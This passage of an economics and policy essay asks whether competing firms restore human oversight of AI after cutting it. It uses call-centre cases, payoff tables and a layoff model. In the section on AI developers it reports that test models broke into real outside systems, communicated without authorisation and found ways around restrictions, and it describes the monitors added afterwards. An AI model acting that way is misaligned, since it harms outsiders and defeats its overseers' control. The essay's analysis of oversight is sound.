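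Rehiring dismissed experts doesn't restore the training of junior staff unless those experts also teach. Ford's veterans do mentor younger engineers, and IBM said it was hiring beginners to secure its future supply of experienced staff. Both companies are trying to restore training, which a count of returning employees doesn't measure, but it will take years to see whether enough of the juniors become experts.

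### From call centres to expert review

The best-documented reversals involve customer service, where all these losses are comparatively easy to repair. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank could both still draw on trained people. Agents need skill to judge how serious a complaint is and find a solution within the rules, but a new agent can probably learn most of it in weeks or months. A supervisor can also listen to her calls and correct her the same day.

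Expert review is harder to rebuild. A doctor who does 500 colonoscopies a year needs four years to reach the 2,000 that each of the Polish doctors had done, on top of medical training. A hospital that wanted to replace doctors whose unaided skill had faded might find that every other hospital used the same system and that its doctors' skills had faded too. The hospital might also not know that it needed to replace anyone, because missed growths can take years to be discovered.

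Most of the cost of training an expert also falls outside the firm that hires her. Catrinescu estimates that training one senior professional costs €433,000, counting tuition, lost earnings and study in her own time, and that she bears 93 percent of it. As long as enough people make that investment, a firm can restore expert review for little more than a salary and recruitment costs. If young people come to doubt that expertise will repay the investment, fewer will train, and a firm that wants experts later may find none to hire at an ordinary wage.

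Firms may still restore expert review sooner when going without it is expensive for them, as it is for lawyers, but training a new expert takes just as long.

An overall rate of reversal can therefore hide what happens to expert review. Suppose that 90 of every 100 AI-related cuts affect call centres and 10 affect expert reviewers, and that firms reverse half of the call-centre cuts and none of the others. The overall rate is 45 percent, but no expert review has returned. A random sample of 30 cuts would include only about three in expert review. A researcher who found that none of the three had been reversed would learn little, because that would happen one time in eight even if firms reversed half of such cuts. She would need to sample expert review separately and wait long enough for firms to have trained new experts.

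## Would the same forces restore oversight under competition?

Even a firm that could find and train new reviewers has to want them back. Commonwealth Bank kept its phone staff after a union dispute, and Amazon required a second reviewer after losing millions of orders. A reader who expects competing firms to restore oversight of AI in the same way is assuming five things:

1. The firm notices when its unchecked AI fails.
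2. The firm itself pays for the failure.
3. Bringing people back costs the firm less than the failure does.
4. Rivals don't take so much business from a firm that restores oversight that it can't afford to.
5. The AI doesn't improve so much in the meantime that the reason for restoring oversight disappears.

If any of these is false for a firm, the firm will probably leave the cut in place unless someone outside forces it to act.

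### Noticing the failure

Some failures are obvious, such as shoppers being unable to check out. Competition can help a firm notice less obvious ones, because one company's public failure gives its rivals a reason to look for the same problem in their own systems. This happened in July 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had run security tests in which its models were supposed to attack only practice targets, but in three cases they got into real computer systems belonging to others. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that, by its own account, the earliest case dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

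The same facts are also the best objection to the premise. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw the company's models communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated the matter. Catching a failure requires someone with time to look for it and someone senior who listens when it is reported.

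Cutting review makes this premise less likely to hold. When the phone company dismisses the people who read transcripts, it loses its best source of information about whether that was a mistake. Its recorded errors may even fall, since it now records only the ones that customers complain about.

### Paying for the failure

Suppose two phone companies compete for the same customers, and each earns $10m a period if both keep their reviewers. Dropping review gains either company $3m a period before the cost of errors, whatever the other does. The company saves $1m on reviewers, and faster refunds bring in $2m from customers who leave the rival. It also loses an amount *e* through its own errors, such as refunds it shouldn't have paid. The table gives one company's profit in millions of dollars.

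| What the company does | Rival keeps review | Rival has dropped review |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps review | 10 | 8 |
| Drops review, *e* = 1 | 12 | 10 |
| Drops review, *e* = 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Drops review, *e* = 5 | 8 | 6 |

A company that believes its errors will cost $1m drops review. If it later learns that they cost $5m, it restores review even if its rival still has no reviewers, because it earns $8m with review and $6m without.

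Suppose that going without review also does $20m of harm to people whom the company doesn't have to compensate. The company's choices stay the same. At *e* = 1 it still drops review, to gain $2m. At *e* = 5 it still restores review, which spares outsiders the $20m, but it would have done the same if the external harm had been zero or $200m. A reversal like this one is evidence that firms respond to private error cost, but not that they respond to external harm.

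The best defence of the second premise is that the two kinds of harm often come from the same mistakes. A customer whom the bot overcharges may leave, complain or sue. Even fairly weak liability could also be enough in this example. At *e* = 1, the company would restore review if it had to pay slightly more than a tenth of the external harm, because $1m plus $2m equals what it gains by dropping review.

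But people can claim only if they know about the harm, can identify someone to claim from, and would recover enough to justify the trouble. The organisation may even profit from its mistakes, as Michigan did from MiDAS's false fraud findings. And a company will act only on the error costs it knows about. If it knows about half of them, then at *e* = 5 it would see a cost of $2.5m, which is less than $3m, and leave the reviewers out.

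### The price of bringing people back

Hiring costs raise the threshold, as they did in the earlier reviewer example. If restoring review costs a one-off $3m and the company looks three periods ahead, errors have to cost more than $4m a period before it acts. The company with $5m of errors still restores review, but one with $3.5m of errors doesn't.

Firms might eventually bring people back because they cost less than AI, even if the AI works well. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) compiles industry price guides that put a call-centre agent in India at 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including office space and management, and a professionally managed voice AI at 4 to 9. The cheapest agents already cost slightly less than the most expensive AI. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3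 per problem resolved, as AI suppliers stop subsidising their prices. Many offshore agents would then be cheaper.

Higher AI prices would lead firms to bring back people who do the work, but not people who check an AI. A firm pays a reviewer's salary on top of the cost of the AI, so if it keeps using the AI after the price rises, it has one more reason to save on review.

*The AI Layoff Trap* cites work by Bastani and Cachon, who found that motivating people to oversee AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Review also costs more per error found when errors are rarer. If having someone read a case costs $2, a firm pays $20 for each error it finds when one case in ten contains an error, and $2,000 when one in a thousand does. At the lower error rate, a firm that loses $500 from a typical error would no longer have someone read every case, even if a few errors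 were disastrous for the customer. It could still afford to have someone read the riskiest cases if it could identify them.

### What rivals do to a firm that goes back

In the table, a rival without reviewers costs the company $2m whether or not the company restores its own. The rival's behaviour therefore doesn't affect the company's choice, and when errors cost $5m, competition doesn't prevent a reversal.

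Competition does more damage when errors are moderately expensive. At *e* = 2, each company does better by dropping review whether or not its rival keeps it, so both drop it and earn $9m each instead of the $10m each they would have earned if both had kept it. The same happens for any error cost between $1m and $3m. Neither company has misjudged the AI, so neither has a mistake to discover or a reason to rehire anyone.

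The problem gets worse if the gain from dropping review depends on whether the rival has reviewers. Customers might accept slow refunds when both companies are slow, but leave a company that is the only slow one. Suppose that dropping review causes errors that cost a company $5m, and that it gains $3m if the rival has reviewers and $6m if it doesn't. If both companies have reviewers, both will keep them. But once both have dropped review, a company that restored it alone would give up $6m to avoid $5m of errors, so neither does. The outcome depends on where the companies started, so this is hysteresis even though hiring costs nothing.

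If errors cost $5m and the larger penalty for being the only slow company applies, two companies that agreed to restore review together would have no reason to drop it again. If errors cost $2m, as in the original table, each would break the agreement as soon as nobody enforced it.

### What *The AI Layoff Trap* says about going back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026) models *N* identical firms that each choose what share α of their tasks to give to AI. A person does a task for a wage *w* and the AI does it for *c*, so the firm saves *s* = *w* − *c* per task. Each additional task is harder to automate than the last, and *k* sets how quickly the difficulty grows.

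Laid-off workers have less to spend, and some of what they used to spend went to these same firms. The sector loses ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* in sales for each automated task, where λ is the share of their income that workers spend in the sector and η is the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace. Because all the firms sell in one market at one price, they share this loss equally. The firm that automated the task keeps the whole saving but bears only ℓ/*N* of the lost sales. It therefore automates until

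α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

whereas the firms' combined profit is highest at α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

One example in the paper has seven firms, a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.30, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and *k* = 1. Automating a task then saves 0.70 and reduces sales by 0.35. Each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although together they would earn the most if each automated 35 percent.

Automating this much is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. When rivals automate, they reduce the firm's sales by an amount it can't influence, so their decisions don't appear in the formula for its best choice. The firms in the model know all of this in advance. Each firm already took its own seventh of the damage into account when it chose how much to automate, so it wouldn't rehire anyone on realising that layoffs shrink the market.

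Firms in the model return work to people only if something in the formula changes. If the AI's cost doubled to 0.60, each firm would automate 35 percent of its tasks, and people would get back 30 of every 100 tasks. A tax of 0.30 on each automated task would have the same effect, and a tax of this kind is the only one of the six policies the paper examines that fully corrects the problem. Fewer competitors would also help, because each firm would bear more of the lost sales. In the typical boomerang story, a firm learns that the AI is worse than it thought, which amounts to discovering a higher *c*. That can't happen in the model, because every firm knows the true cost from the start.

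The paper also calls automation decisions "substantially irreversible" in arguing that firms couldn't deter one another by threatening to retaliate. This irreversibility is an assumption about the world, not a result of the model. The formula implies that automation would return to its old level if costs returned to theirs.

The trap also concerns lost demand, not lost oversight. If every laid-off worker immediately found a job at the same pay, η would equal 1 and the trap would disappear, but still nobody would be checking the AI. A monopolist also escapes the trap, because it bears the whole loss of sales, but it could still ignore harm that its AI does to people who aren't its customers. Cutting oversight resembles the trap in that firms keep the savings while others bear much of the loss. The model can't show how strong the resulting incentive is when the loss comes from AI errors.

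One extension of the model, in which AI also lets a firm produce more, is closer to the worry about rivalry. Each firm expects to win customers from the others by automating, so they all automate further. Since they all expand equally, none of them gains customers from the others. In this extension, better AI increases the excess automation.

### Whether better AI removes the reason

If the next version of a system makes few errors, a firm may never need to bring back the reviewers it dismissed. The fifth premise is therefore weakest for simple, stable tasks such as telling a customer whether a payment has arrived.

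The pressure to restore oversight is stronger where firms respond to better AI by giving it harder work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. The new one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. This persistence helped the model solve difficult problems, but it also meant the model needed supervision that the weaker ones didn't.

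An improvement in the AI can also remove the firm's reason to keep reviewers while most of the harm to other people remains. Suppose a new bot reduces the cost of errors to the phone company from $5m to $2m, and the harm to people outside it from $20m to $15m. The company drops review again because review now costs more than it saves the company, and people outside lose the protection they had gained as a side effect.

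### When someone outside forces the firm

Unions, courts and regulators can make a firm bring people back even when doing so is not in its interest. Such a reversal refutes the claim that replacing people with AI is strictly irreversible. If the outside pressure was exceptional, however, the reversal is still compatible with a ratchet, in which replacement is hard to undo under ordinary conditions.

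To show hysteresis, one would have to know whether less force than it took to reverse the cut would have prevented it. Suppose a phone company gains $3m by dropping review but loses $2.5m to errors. If a regulator fines companies without review $1m a period, a company that still has its reviewers keeps them, because errors and the fine would together exceed the gain. A company that has already dismissed them will rehire only if errors and fines together exceed $4m, so it accepts the fine. The regulator would need a fine of more than $1.5m to get the reviewers back, although a fine of just over $0.5m would have been enough to keep them.

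Compulsion can be routine. If inspectors made some firms add reviewers every year, oversight would rise through an ordinary process, which would count against a ratchet. A state supreme court ruling, as in the MiDAS case, is not routine. Some laws prevent firms from cutting oversight in the first place, so there is nothing to reverse. Ravindran and colleagues cite Indian rules that require a qualified person to sign off statutory audits and a driver to have "effective control" of a vehicle.

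A rule that binds every competitor also means that a firm afraid to restore review alone doesn't have to. It works less well if some competitors are outside its jurisdiction. *The AI Layoff Trap* warns that a tax on automation in one country could push automation abroad, and companies could presumably move unreviewed AI work abroad too.

If a firm restores oversight only because it is forced to, it also has no reason to do it well. It may hire one reviewer for a thousand cases a day, or dismiss her when the order expires. It may also make its cuts elsewhere, as Commonwealth Bank reportedly did with its outsourced chat workers.

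### The AI developers' restored safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic are closer than any bank or phone company to the situation that worries people, because they compete intensely and their systems can harm outsiders. In 2026, both stopped some work after safety failures and resumed it with more supervision.

OpenAI discovered the behaviour of its long-running model during limited, monitored use inside the company. It paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that evaluates the whole session instead of each action separately. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. OpenAI then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged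 the ones they missed to be minor. By 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

This improved people's ability to notice what the model was doing and stop it, but it didn't bring back people whom AI had replaced. Use of the model resumed with software watching the sessions and a person stepping in when the software raises an alarm. OpenAI was also adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often, which it said it could do without weakening the safeguards. That may be right, since people stop paying attention to a monitor that raises too many false alarms. But a ratchet toward less oversight would also start from this kind of routine pressure.

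No court or union seems to have forced this pause, so it is some evidence that a company facing competition will act on its own. It was a fairly easy case, though, because the model was in limited internal use and the company wasn't withdrawing a product from paying customers. The pause also left a gap. The day after the post appeared, OpenAI disclosed the failure, during an evaluation, that led Anthropic to check its own records. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that OpenAI announced in August that it was slowing much of its model development while it secured its training and testing.

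Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) begins earlier and describes oversight weakening without anyone deciding to cut it. By the spring, staff were producing training exercises for the company's models faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide what to do with each exercise that the automated checks flagged, and problems began to outpace fixes. In April the company froze all changes to the exercises for about a month. It rebuilt its review process, found faults in more than 10 percent of the exercises, and put those back only after someone had fixed them.

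This freeze is the best evidence here against a strict ratchet. Anthropic restored review months before it knew of the July incidents, apparently because its staff saw that they couldn't keep up. Even so, some reviewers of the flagged exercises wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and faulty exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

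The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and set conditions for their return to their old work. Most teams had met the conditions by early summer. In July, the company learned that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training exercises. The tests resumed with a system that blocks attempts to leave the test environment and alerts a person. By 31 August most of the training had also resumed, but some exercises were still waiting for a person to review them and others for better monitoring software. Holding exercises back until a person has reviewed them is full human review, and it delays work the company wants to do.

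The models harmed outsiders by breaking into other organisations' systems, but the companies themselves soon faced bad publicity, letters from Congress and, as Dey reports, talks with European regulators. We therefore can't tell whether either company would have paused over harm that nobody could trace to it. Neither company had to restore safeguards alone, either. Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic revealed its pause only weeks after OpenAI had announced a similar one, so neither fell far behind the other.

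Anthropic's next step was a better test of whether a developer will hold back by itself. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no incident had caused the delay and that the company acted "proactively". He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

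It isn't clear that anyone punished Anthropic for the pause. In its stock market filing, the company warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). But the filing included about 94 pages of risks, and companies list many that never materialise. On the day Amodei published his essay about the delay, the shares were up about 10 percent. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as the price had dipped below its initial level the week before, but investors don't seem to have been alarmed.

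The same essay contains a clearer sign of competition's effect. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Amodei recommended developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, though he said it might increase. He may have had technical reasons for starting low. More likely, a company that restrains itself alone chooses a limit that won't put it too far behind its competitors. Anthropic had called in August for a way to coordinate and verify the pace of development across the industry.

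Most of what is known about these episodes comes from the two companies, which added more software than people. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that monitoring becomes harder as models advance. Even if it restored every safeguard it once had, it could still oversee its newest models less well than its old ones.

### When nobody comes back

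A lasting cut isn't necessarily sticky. The phone company may never rehire its reviewers because the bot hardly ever makes a mistake. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the demand for oversight would then have fallen along with the oversight achieved, and the gap between them might be no larger than before.

A reversal rate doesn't show how often firms correct their mistakes unless we also know how many of the cuts were mistakes. If 100 firms drop human review, the AI might turn out to be good enough without it in 60 of them and not in the other 40. If half of those 40 restore their reviewers, firms have corrected half of their mistakes, but the reversal rate is only 20 percent, which could be misread as strong evidence that firms rarely undo bad cuts. If 80 of the cuts had been mistakes, the same 20 reversals would have corrected only a quarter of them.

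Ravindran and colleagues similarly treat reversal as one of seven paths that automation can take. In their account, firms reverse when quality falls below an acceptable level. Their example is a "Klarna-style reversal", although Klarna's assistant went on to take over more work. Firms whose quality stays acceptable don't go back and have no reason to.

But "acceptable" usually means acceptable to the firm. The firm may also have kept the cut because it doesn't know about the errors, because customers bear the consequences, or because rehiring costs too much, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

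A falling error rate wouldn't necessarily reduce the need for oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that automated systems produce more work that needs checking and that their decisions may carry higher stakes. If a bot's error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent while it goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to 10,000, its wrong decisions double from 50 a week to 100.

Someone has to check what the AI did to find out whether an unreversed cut is harmless. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI developers review past work to see how well their oversight performed, which they rate as the most laborious of their suggestions for tracking oversight. It would be much easier for a phone company. If a former reviewer read 300 randomly chosen refund decisions and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The review would take her 20 hours at four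 minutes per decision.
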